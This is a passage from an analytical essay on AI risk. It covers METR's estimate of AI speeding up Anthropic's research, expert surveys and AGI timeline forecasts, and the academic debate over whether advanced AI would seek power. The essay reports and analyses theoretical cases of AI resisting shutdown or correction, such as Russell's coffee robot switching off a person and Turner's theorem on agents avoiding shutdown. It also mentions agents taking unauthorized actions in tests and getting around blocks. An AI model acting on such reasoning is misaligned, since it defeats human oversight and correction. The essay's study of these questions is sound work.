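The finding goes further than Anthropic's September statement and the evidence available to Naam. METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, traces how the estimate rose from at least 1.5 times in one Anthropic document to 1.7 in another, then to 1.9 when METR added the newest internal models. The finding also weakens Marcus's claim that Anthropic had only made coding faster, because the models were improving faster too.

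Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. METR also warned that the index consists of easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

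Progress can also speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. Human researchers invented the method behind those models, and its benefits could run out.

Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence. If the staff were even roughly right, most of the extra work did not speed up progress, since the company's pace only doubled. That fits Chollet's argument that experiments, computing power or human decisions hold research back. But METR's researchers saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months. They were not confident about this and had changed their minds several times.

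Progress can double in pace without becoming self-sustaining. A fixed amount of help from AI could make research permanently twice as fast without making it accelerate further, and computing power was also growing throughout the period. If progress were self-sustaining, the pace would keep rising even if the company stopped adding people and computers. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, and McCandlish said that METR had concluded AI could not yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

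## Etzioni, expert surveys and forecasts of when AGI will come

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic led several forecasters to expect advanced AI much sooner. A decade earlier, most senior AI researchers had thought it was far off, and Oren Etzioni used their survey answers to argue that superintelligence was not a threat worth worrying about.

### One question and eighty answers

In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, sent a question to 193 of its Fellows on Etzioni's behalf. Fellows are researchers the society has honoured for major contributions, usually over at least ten years. Etzioni gave them Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, and asked when they thought it would arrive. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016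 survey*, 80 (41%) replied.

| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

The ten years ended in March 2026, or in September counting from Etzioni's article about the results. No superintelligence had appeared, so the Fellows were right to avoid the first answer. This confirms little else, because all 80 made the same prediction for those ten years, whether they expected superintelligence in 2030 or never. Bostrom and Stuart Russell had not predicted it by 2026 either. The other answers cannot be tested against each other until 2041, unless superintelligence arrives first, in which case only the six who chose 10–25 years will have been right.

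The survey also didn't measure how sure respondents were. A Fellow who saw a 30% chance of superintelligence by 2041 would probably have ticked "more than 25 years", as would one who saw a 1% chance. Yet a 30% chance of such a large change would be a good reason for concern.

Russell himself had given that answer despite worrying about the risk. In their reply, Dafoe and Russell pointed to Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which had asked about the consequences directly. More than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. More than half also thought human-level AI was over 25 years away from being 50% likely. Dafoe and Russell remarked that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

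Etzioni answered that people should assess claims about risk using data, and that his article had supplied some. He did not defend the inference that AGI poses no threat because it is far off.

### Four warning signs

In a 2020 article, Etzioni proposed a more practical way to settle the matter. He listed developments that would show human-level AI was getting close, and called them canaries, after the birds that miners used to detect poisonous gas. He excluded victories at games, which he credited to human engineers, much as Chollet had. He also excluded the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because he thought human-level AI would already exist by the time a machine passed it. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a critical reply on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his article in full.

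His first sign was a machine that formulates its own learning problems. A teenager who wants to be independent decides to learn to drive, takes lessons, notices that her parking is poor and practises it. Etzioni argued that in machine learning, people do every step except the last, finding patterns in data. He said that calling this "machine learning" is like saying that baby penguins fish when their parents bring them food. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), he said that a program would pass this test if it could choose what to learn, label the data and write the formula that measures its own errors.

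AI agents now do part of this, but they are much better at working out how to learn something than at deciding what is worth learning. They can write training code and prepare data once a researcher has set the goal, and Astra worked out the aims of the ARC-AGI-3 games for itself. People still choose OpenAI's research priorities, though, and models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations.

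The second sign was self-driving cars that match human drivers, including in rare situations such as a person in a wheelchair crossing the street. Waymo reports from its own studies that its driverless taxis have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same areas. But the taxis still run only within set areas, and remote staff advise them in unclear situations. Etzioni supported using limited self-driving cars once they reduced accidents, but said that only human-level driving would count as the sign. By his test, self-driving cars are close in some cities but have not reached that level in general.

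The third sign is an AI doctor that can interview patients, consider complications, consult colleagues and cope with the unexpected. Google's research system AMIE has done some of this in text conversations with actors playing patients. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, specialists rated it above family doctors on most measures. AMIE did not examine anyone or take responsibility for patients over several months.

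The fourth sign was a limited Turing test, and AI has passed it. When Etzioni told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy did not fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what to do, Alexa could not answer. He said a substantive conversation with Alexa on a rich topic would count as a warning. Today's chatbots routinely hold such conversations. He also told Stanford HAI that he would begin a serious Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and that GPT-3 was not reliable enough to take it. Less than three years later, GPT-4 scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics, according to OpenAI.

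Etzioni wrote that after a sign of human-level AI appeared, people would have "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni* objects that there may not be much time left if the sign means human-level AI is near, and that off-switches and prohibitions are much harder to design than he assumed. The critic agreed with him that AI would probably not formulate its own learning problems within ten years, but agents were doing part of that within six.

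Early in 2026 Etzioni, who had co-founded the agent company Vercept, told GeekWire that an agent might save him an hour and a half on one task and produce garbage on a nearly identical one. "We haven't achieved artificial reliability," he said. He rejected the idea that AI was a new digital species and called agents "still tools". In 2020 he had argued that machines could not understand a simple sentence. Inconsistency, his objection in 2026, is a much smaller failing, though he raised it before Astra's release.

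### What newer surveys ask

The AAAI surveyed researchers again for its March 2025 report on the future of AI research. About three quarters of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This supports Marcus and LeCun's doubts about scaling, but the question was not about when AGI would arrive. It is also unclear whether respondents would have counted later reasoning models as a current approach.

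Other surveys and forecasts do give dates, but for different milestones:

| Source | When asked | Milestone | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Unaided machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
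| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a language test, a mathematics exam and a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes a harder Turing test, knowledge and programming tests, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |

The first two rows come from the same survey of 2,778 researchers, whose forecasts depended heavily on how the question was worded. Machines that could outperform people at every task could presumably do every job, yet the respondents' date for the automation of every job was 69 years later. The two answers cannot both reflect a settled opinion about when AI will overtake people.

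When asked about the consequences, 68% of the survey's respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Many of them therefore saw a serious risk in a technology they thought might be decades away, as Dafoe and Russell had argued.

In September 2026 AI Impacts published its next survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The researchers had answered in 2024, so their responses were already two years old.

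The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reported its panel's views in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). To meet its high standard for AGI, a system must be better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. If that happens, the median date is 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance of AGI by then (0.8 × 0.5). The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

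Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus expect the weaker milestone much sooner than the harder one, partly because it is easier. Several of its tests resemble Etzioni's limited Turing tests. The harder milestone includes assembling a model car, which hardly matters for Carlsmith's argument, and slow progress in robotics could delay that milestone even if AI had surpassed people at research.

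### AI Futures and the year 2034

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, has given some of the shortest forecasts, but it lengthened them in December 2025. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported 2034 as the group's new date for superintelligence and quoted its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as giving "around 2030" for his own forecast. Some people have since said that Kokotajlo moved his AGI forecast to 2034, which confuses AGI with superintelligence and ignores what the group has published since. The July 2034 estimate came from the median assumptions of Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland, as quoted by the blogger jessicata.

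| Published | Forecaster | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Lifland | Automated coder | May 2031 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | March 2032 |
| December 2025 | Lifland | Superintelligence | July 2034 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

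AI reaches the "automated coder" milestone when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than he had assumed. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him so much that he lowered his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle with 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one.

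Four months later, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), the group acknowledged that nobody knew which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would be. It added a second method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, measured as the gain over their normal speed. If engineers work at three times their normal speed, the gain is 2. One doubling takes it to 4, or five times normal speed. The forecasters extend the trend until the gain reaches the level they expect from an automated coder.

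The largest change came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the authors forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed progress. They defined this as the point when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They had calculated from METR's estimates that AI was already making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the pace in *AI 2027*.

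This update depends heavily on METR's very uncertain estimate from one company. The authors also published quickly and said their modelling might contain errors. Lifland's date had already moved forward by more than four years in under a year, so new evidence could easily change it again.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting by expecting full superintelligence that year. By Mowshowitz's account, Paul Christiano, a longtime AI alignment researcher, thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause in development.

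### Who has been right so far

Etzioni has often warned that every generation of AI researchers expects too much. People thought human-level intelligence was close when the Logic Theorist program proved theorems in the 1950s, and they had similar hopes for the expert systems that came later. *Is This the Singularity?* cites the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 prediction that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. That deadline passed in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists also failed.

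Predictions about 2025 did little better. The blogger jessicata collected and scored a sample of them and found that most overestimated AI. Elon Musk had forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then, which she judged mostly false. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, which she also judged false. Anthropic put the share of its own code at just over 80% in May 2026, eight months after the end of that period. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. None did, but in September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of these problems, Navier–Stokes. If the proof holds, his forecast was early by less than a year.

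She cautioned that people who make striking near-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI, so her sample does not represent everyone who is worried about it.

Experts have underestimated progress on benchmarks. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The institute wrote in 2026 that its median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating benchmark progress. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, respondents' central date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier.

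The roboticist Rodney Brooks's record as a skeptic is unusually easy to check, because he published a long list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every January since. He predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts ChatGPT as fulfilling this, though ChatGPT is itself a deep-learning system. He also predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. Waymo has offered such rides to anyone in San Francisco since 2024. Brooks stresses that people still help the cars remotely, but passengers get the service he described. It is too early to judge his prediction that no robot will seem as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048.

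In these examples, people who predicted that AI would soon take over whole jobs were usually wrong, and so were people who predicted slow progress on well-defined tests. Hacking and much of AI research are more like the tests than like a radiologist's job, because a program can often check whether an attempt has worked. The skeptics' record on jobs is therefore weak evidence that AI will be slow to gain the capabilities that matter most for a takeover.

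### Twenty-two forecasters who tried to agree

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg et al., 2024) describes a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project that examined why informed people disagree so much about the risk. The project brought together 11 concerned AI experts and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks exchanging arguments and questioning each other. At the end, the median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the skeptics. Neither group had moved far towards the other.

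The participants also looked for events before 2030 that should bring their forecasts closer together. An event can narrow the gap, on average, only if the two sides disagree about how likely it is. Suppose a concerned forecaster gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and considers a warning event 80% likely. She would raise her estimate to 22.5% if the event happened and lower it to 10% if it did not, which averages 20%. A skeptic who thinks the event is only 20% likely would expect her estimate to average 12.5% (0.2 × 22.5% + 0.8 × 10%). If the skeptic is right about the event, much of the gap should disappear.

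The real participants found no question that useful. One of their best was whether METR or a similar organization would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty, and most of the disagreement would remain whatever the answer was.

The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer timescale. When asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction or a large fall in population or well-being, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. So much of their disagreement was about how soon serious harm might come. The project was small and took place before reasoning models existed, so its participants might respond differently to the evidence of 2026. Still, its results are a reason to doubt that any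 single benchmark or incident will settle the argument.

### Mars, an asteroid and when to prepare

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Etzioni quoted him in 2020 and said he would agree at least until the warning signs appeared. He thought the fear of a takeover distracted people from current problems such as unemployment and discrimination by algorithms.

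Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that when to start preparing depends on how long the preparation takes as well as on when the danger arrives. If astronomers discovered an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work. He also thought Ng's comparison was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are spending huge sums on building more capable AI. He suggested that a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

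Nobody can calculate when AGI will arrive, or be certain that it will, the way astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path. That uncertainty does not justify waiting if preparation could take decades. A stronger objection to starting early is that the work may prepare for the wrong kind of system. Russell described the danger in 2019 as a machine pursuing a fixed objective that people had specified, but the leading agents of 2026 are language models that learned from text and take new instructions for each task. So some early research will be wasted. But *Response to Oren Etzioni* points to work that cannot wait, such as finding out which approaches to AGI would be easiest to make safe, because developers need to know this before they commit to one.

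Etzioni also compared the argument for early preparation to Pascal's wager, in which even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is supposed to justify belief in God. He objected that one could equally imagine a god who punishes Christians, so such reasoning can justify anything. This criticism is fair when someone relies on an enormous loss to make up for a negligible probability, but the probabilities in this debate are not negligible. Even the skeptics' 0.12% corresponds to an expected loss of almost ten million lives if the catastrophe killed all eight billion people.

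Ng's comparison is also weaker now because it assumed that advanced AI was far away. The entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan offered a newer version in 2026, likening the chance of extinction by AI to the chance that aliens might land tomorrow (Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*). Kaplan has argued that something like AGI may already exist, so his confidence must rest on how AI will behave and what people can do about it.

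In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Toby Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of science, but he could not rule out its arrival within nine months. He warned that uncertainty does not entitle people to pick whichever date suits them. He thinks governments should protect themselves against an early arrival and also start on treaties and institutions that may take many years to build.

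## Whether an advanced AI would seek power

Someone who thinks even a very capable machine would have no reason to take over need not worry if AGI arrives early. Carlsmith's argument, however, depends on the assumption that some capable systems would find power worth pursuing.

### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun made the best-known case against the assumption that an advanced AI would seek power. They think people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in primate evolution. Natural selection gave animals a survival instinct, and intelligence serves that instinct, as horns or claws do. AI systems did not evolve, so they need not have the instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose.

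Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males fight over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only the males sometimes fight. Zador and LeCun conclude that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, the psychologist Steven Pinker similarly traces the fear of a robot takeover to a "muzzy conception of intelligence" that owes more to Nietzsche's will to power than to modern science.

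Etzioni argued in a 2014 essay that intelligence does not imply autonomy, and that people who fear AI mistakenly expect a smart computer to form its own goals and have a will of its own. A chess program, for example, can beat every human player without ever deciding to start a game.

Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence does not supply a goal. Bostrom agrees, and his orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But he concludes that nobody should count on a superintelligent machine having harmless goals. The evolutionary argument is also less reassuring about language models than about machines that engineers design from scratch. Although a language model did not evolve, it learned from text written by people and may have picked up some of their evolved ambitions.

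Etzioni's distinction is also sound, but developers can add autonomy to an intelligent system. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that they can do this by building a language model into a larger system that carries out the model's plans. The engineer Eric Drexler has described the alternative that made Carlsmith hesitate, a collection of specialized AI services with no general agent. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* notes that there may be pressure to build agents anyway.

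### Means that suit almost any goal

In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same things, and in 2012 Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed five means that would help an AI achieve most goals: surviving, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring more resources. The least obvious is keeping its present goals. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has a reason to stop someone from reprogramming it to make staples, because it can predict that the change would lead to fewer paperclips.

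Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee, which it cannot do if somebody switches it off. In one version, a person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Suppose the robot scores 1 point only for delivering the coffee and has a 1% chance of being switched off if it doesn't press the button. Its expected score is 0.99 if it ignores the button and 1 if it presses it. Pressing the button is therefore the best plan, even though nobody gave the robot any hatred, ambition or fear of death.

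The result depends on the robot's score counting nothing else. If its designers subtract 0.02 points for harming a person, pressing the button scores 0.98 and the robot doesn't press it. But if the chance of being switched off rises to 5%, ignoring the button scores 0.95, so the robot presses it despite the penalty. The designers therefore have to think of each harm in advance and set a large enough penalty for it.

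### The 2019 exchange

LeCun and Russell argued about the coffee robot on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun posted a link to his article with Zador. Zador and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, joined in. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion.

LeCun said he understood the argument but that it would matter only in a fantasy world where people were smart enough to build a superintelligent machine and stupid enough to give it an objective without safeguards. He compared this to building cars without brakes. He added that the robot would have no reason to protect itself after delivering the coffee. If a safeguard failed, he said, people could add new terms to the objective, much as they use education and laws to influence each other. He expected this to be easier with machines because engineers can modify them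 directly.

Zador doubted that killing people would be the robot's best plan, since they might retaliate. Russell replied that it was the best plan in the situation he had described. Russell's example proves that a machine can have a reason to protect itself without any survival instinct, but it does not show how often harming people would be the best plan in the real world, which was Zador's point.

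Russell's stronger answer to LeCun's claim that nobody would be so stupid was that people give machines the wrong objectives all the time, for example when social media companies maximize clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped doing so several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun found the episode unremarkable, since people had noticed the bad effects and corrected them. A comment in *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more* says the two disagree because LeCun fixes problems as they come up and looks for a theory afterwards, while Russell wants a theory first.

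Near the end, LeCun said he thought they agreed that nobody can predict everything a set of incentives will lead to, so people must be able to update a machine's objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. He thought they disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that nobody could change, which he considered low. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. Bengio also warned that as AI systems become more powerful, their mistakes will do more damage and leave people less time to react.

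LeCun compared AI to early jetliners, some of which lost their wings before engineers improved the design. That method works if people survive the first failures and can then repair the machine. Instrumental convergence makes that repair doubtful, because a machine with a reason to keep its present goals has a reason to resist correction. LeCun also noted that no AI system at the time could think up new strategies in the real world. AI agents now do this routinely, and some have taken unauthorized actions in tests.

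### A theorem about keeping options open

In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, the AI researcher Alexander Turner found confusion on both sides of the debate. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) had tried to replace examples with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They wanted to know whether people feared power-seeking machines only because they pictured the machines as human.

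In a simple example, an agent at a fork can go left to a single final outcome, A, or right to a junction where it can choose between three final outcomes, B, C and D. Each outcome's reward is drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. The optimal policy, meaning the rule of behaviour that earns the most reward, leads to the outcome with the largest reward. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have it, so the optimal policy is to go right three times in four. With *k* outcomes on the right, the share is *k*/(*k* + 1).

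Turner and colleagues define the power an agent has in state *s* as how well it could do from there on average, over the rewards it might have:

POWER(*s*) = [(1 − γ) / γ] × average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The fraction at the front turns the total into an average per step. If the agent stays forever in the outcome it reaches, its power at the junction is the average of the largest of three random numbers, which is 3/4. Its power at A is the average of one random number, or 1/2. So the path that is usually best also leads to more power.

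The theorem does not require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 orders. Six of these put the 10 on A, and 18 put it on the right path. Turner and colleagues use "most" reward functions to mean most reshufflings of this kind. Roughly, if the possibilities on one path include a relabelled copy of those on another, the first path is optimal in at least as many reshufflings as the second.

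A machine that is switched off stays off, so it can't reach any other outcome. Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown if they care about the distant future as much as the present. In Pac-Man, one of their examples, most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states make it best to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring.

The theorem rests on several assumptions:

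- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained systems rarely do in complex environments.
- The environment has the required symmetry, so that one set of possibilities really does contain a copy of another.
- Every reshuffling counts equally. Turner and colleagues note that developers try to choose good rewards, which makes some reshufflings more likely than others.

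They also conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they did not prove it.

Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) to many imperfect decision-makers, provided that changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), predicts that trained systems will tend to seek power "insofar as" they optimize the reward they were trained on. We cannot determine from the mathematics how far they optimize that reward.

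### Whether power is worth its price

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims: that power would be useful to have, and that pursuing it would be rational. The argument for catastrophe needs the second claim. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not going to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and might not work. Similarly, a machine whose only goal was to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to develop advanced technology first.

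Gallow then imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are chosen at random from all possible desires. If she makes a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is acquiring resources. But Gallow finds that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her present desires, and acts that give her more choices later.

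The tendency to avoid chance arises because a gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes, so it is less likely than the value of a certain outcome to be very high or very low. Suppose Sia can have one outcome for certain or choose one of two coin tosses, each between two other outcomes. If the values of all five outcomes follow the same bell curve, the certain outcome is the best option about 37% of the time, compared with 33% if all three options were equally likely to be best.

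Gallow's third tendency is consistent with Turner's theorem, so he mainly disputes what people infer from the theorem. Having more choices later is not the same as having more resources or surviving longer. Gallow also replied to critics that an act which opens up many later choices makes the future less predictable, which counts against choosing it, and that he did not know which tendency would be stronger.

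Defenders of instrumental convergence can answer that an agent rarely chooses between just two complete plans. If Sia has ten plans that are equally likely to be best, and nine of them begin with acquiring computers, she will begin that way nine times in ten. Neither Gallow nor Turner answers the empirical question of how many real plans begin with gaining power.

Gallow concludes that the three tendencies give weak support at best to Bostrom's claim that catastrophe is the default outcome. The second tendency still counts against LeCun's argument, which relied on people being able to change a machine's objectives.

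### How much power an agent would want

Thorstad argues in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and later in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, that showing that AI systems would pursue power is not enough to show that they would cause a catastrophe. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. For a catastrophe, an AI has to want power so much that it is willing to permanently disempower humanity to get it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor, because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

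Thorstad thinks Turner's theorem does not come close to establishing such a strong desire. In the theorem, "power" means the ability to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales gains power by getting into a better position to save them.

Thorstad also objects to counting outcomes. Suppose designers replace outcome A, in which the machine is off, with a place called Dreamland. The machine can never leave Dreamland, but it can choose between nine harmless activities there, such as different ways of counting sheep. There are now nine outcomes on the left and three on the right, so the optimal policy goes left three times in four. If the theorem were a good guide to real machines, designers could make them safe by telling them about Dreamland. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting as much the same. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply,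 but it implies that the number of outcomes was never a good guide to what the agent would do.

The Dreamland example defeats the simple counting argument, but Tarsney gives a version of instrumental convergence that does not depend on counting. He compares the sets of outcomes an agent can bring about. If a machine that keeps running can still choose to do nothing, or to enter Dreamland later, it has every option it would have had after shutdown, plus others. A machine with random goals is therefore more likely to choose to keep running than to shut down. The tendency may be slight, and Tarsney admits that the comparison is idealized.

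Thorstad's last objection is that the share of reshuffled rewards that favour avoiding shutdown is weak evidence about an AI whose developers trained it towards particular values. He uses himself as an analogy. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Anyone can swap the two numbers on paper, but that does not mean he could easily have become a robber, because his upbringing was never likely to produce such values.

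He expects this training to work fairly well, because language models already understand a lot about morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused. The refusal shows that the model knows what people consider wrong, but it is much weaker evidence of how an agent would behave during a long task, and a system hiding a harmful goal would give the same answer.

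### When power can't be ranked

Tarsney found a limit to his own result. In most real choices, an agent has to give up some options to gain others, and then it may be impossible to say which choice brings more power without knowing the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One kind of power lets the agent rule out an outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of one outcome to a half, leaving each of the others with a chance of one sixth. The table shows the expected value of each to two agents:

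| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, three worth 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily pleased agent chooses the first kind of power and the other agent chooses the second. Someone who did not know an agent's goals could not predict which kind it would choose.

This problem shrinks as the agent comes closer to total control. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so having that power is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the agent's goals. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to be a better guide to how an AI will behave when it has a good chance of near-absolute power than when it faces many strong rivals. He thinks a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than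 enough to worry about. But he does not claim that the goals of real AI systems will be close to random.

### From ideal agents to trained models

Russell's robot, Turner's optimal policies, Gallow's Sia and Tarsney's agents are all idealizations, because each always takes the action that best serves a consistent set of goals. The systems companies build are neural networks whose behaviour depends on their training, and they may not pursue any fixed goal. Thorstad's point about upbringing applies to these systems, and other critics have focused on them too.

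Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" that AI systems can be goal-directed to different degrees. Businesses have reasons to want AI that pursues goals, but the degree that is useful may fall well short of the relentless maximizing that makes takeover attractive. An AI might also care only about the near future. Suppose an agent at Turner's fork can have outcome A immediately but must wait for the choice of three, and each day of waiting reduces the value by 10%. On average, A is worth 0.50, while the choice of three is worth 0.75 without a delay, 0.55 after three days and 0.49 after four, so the agent would take A rather than wait four days. An agent this impatient would have little reason to pursue a takeover that needed years of preparation.

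The best reply to Grace is that training selects for the pursuit of goals. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, which strengthens habits that help it complete them, including persistence and finding ways around obstacles. An agent that stops when a website blocks it will receive less reward than one that finds another way in. Companies also want agents that can work on a project for weeks, and they train them to do it. Developers can also reward models for respecting limits, but only where they can tell whether the models have done so.

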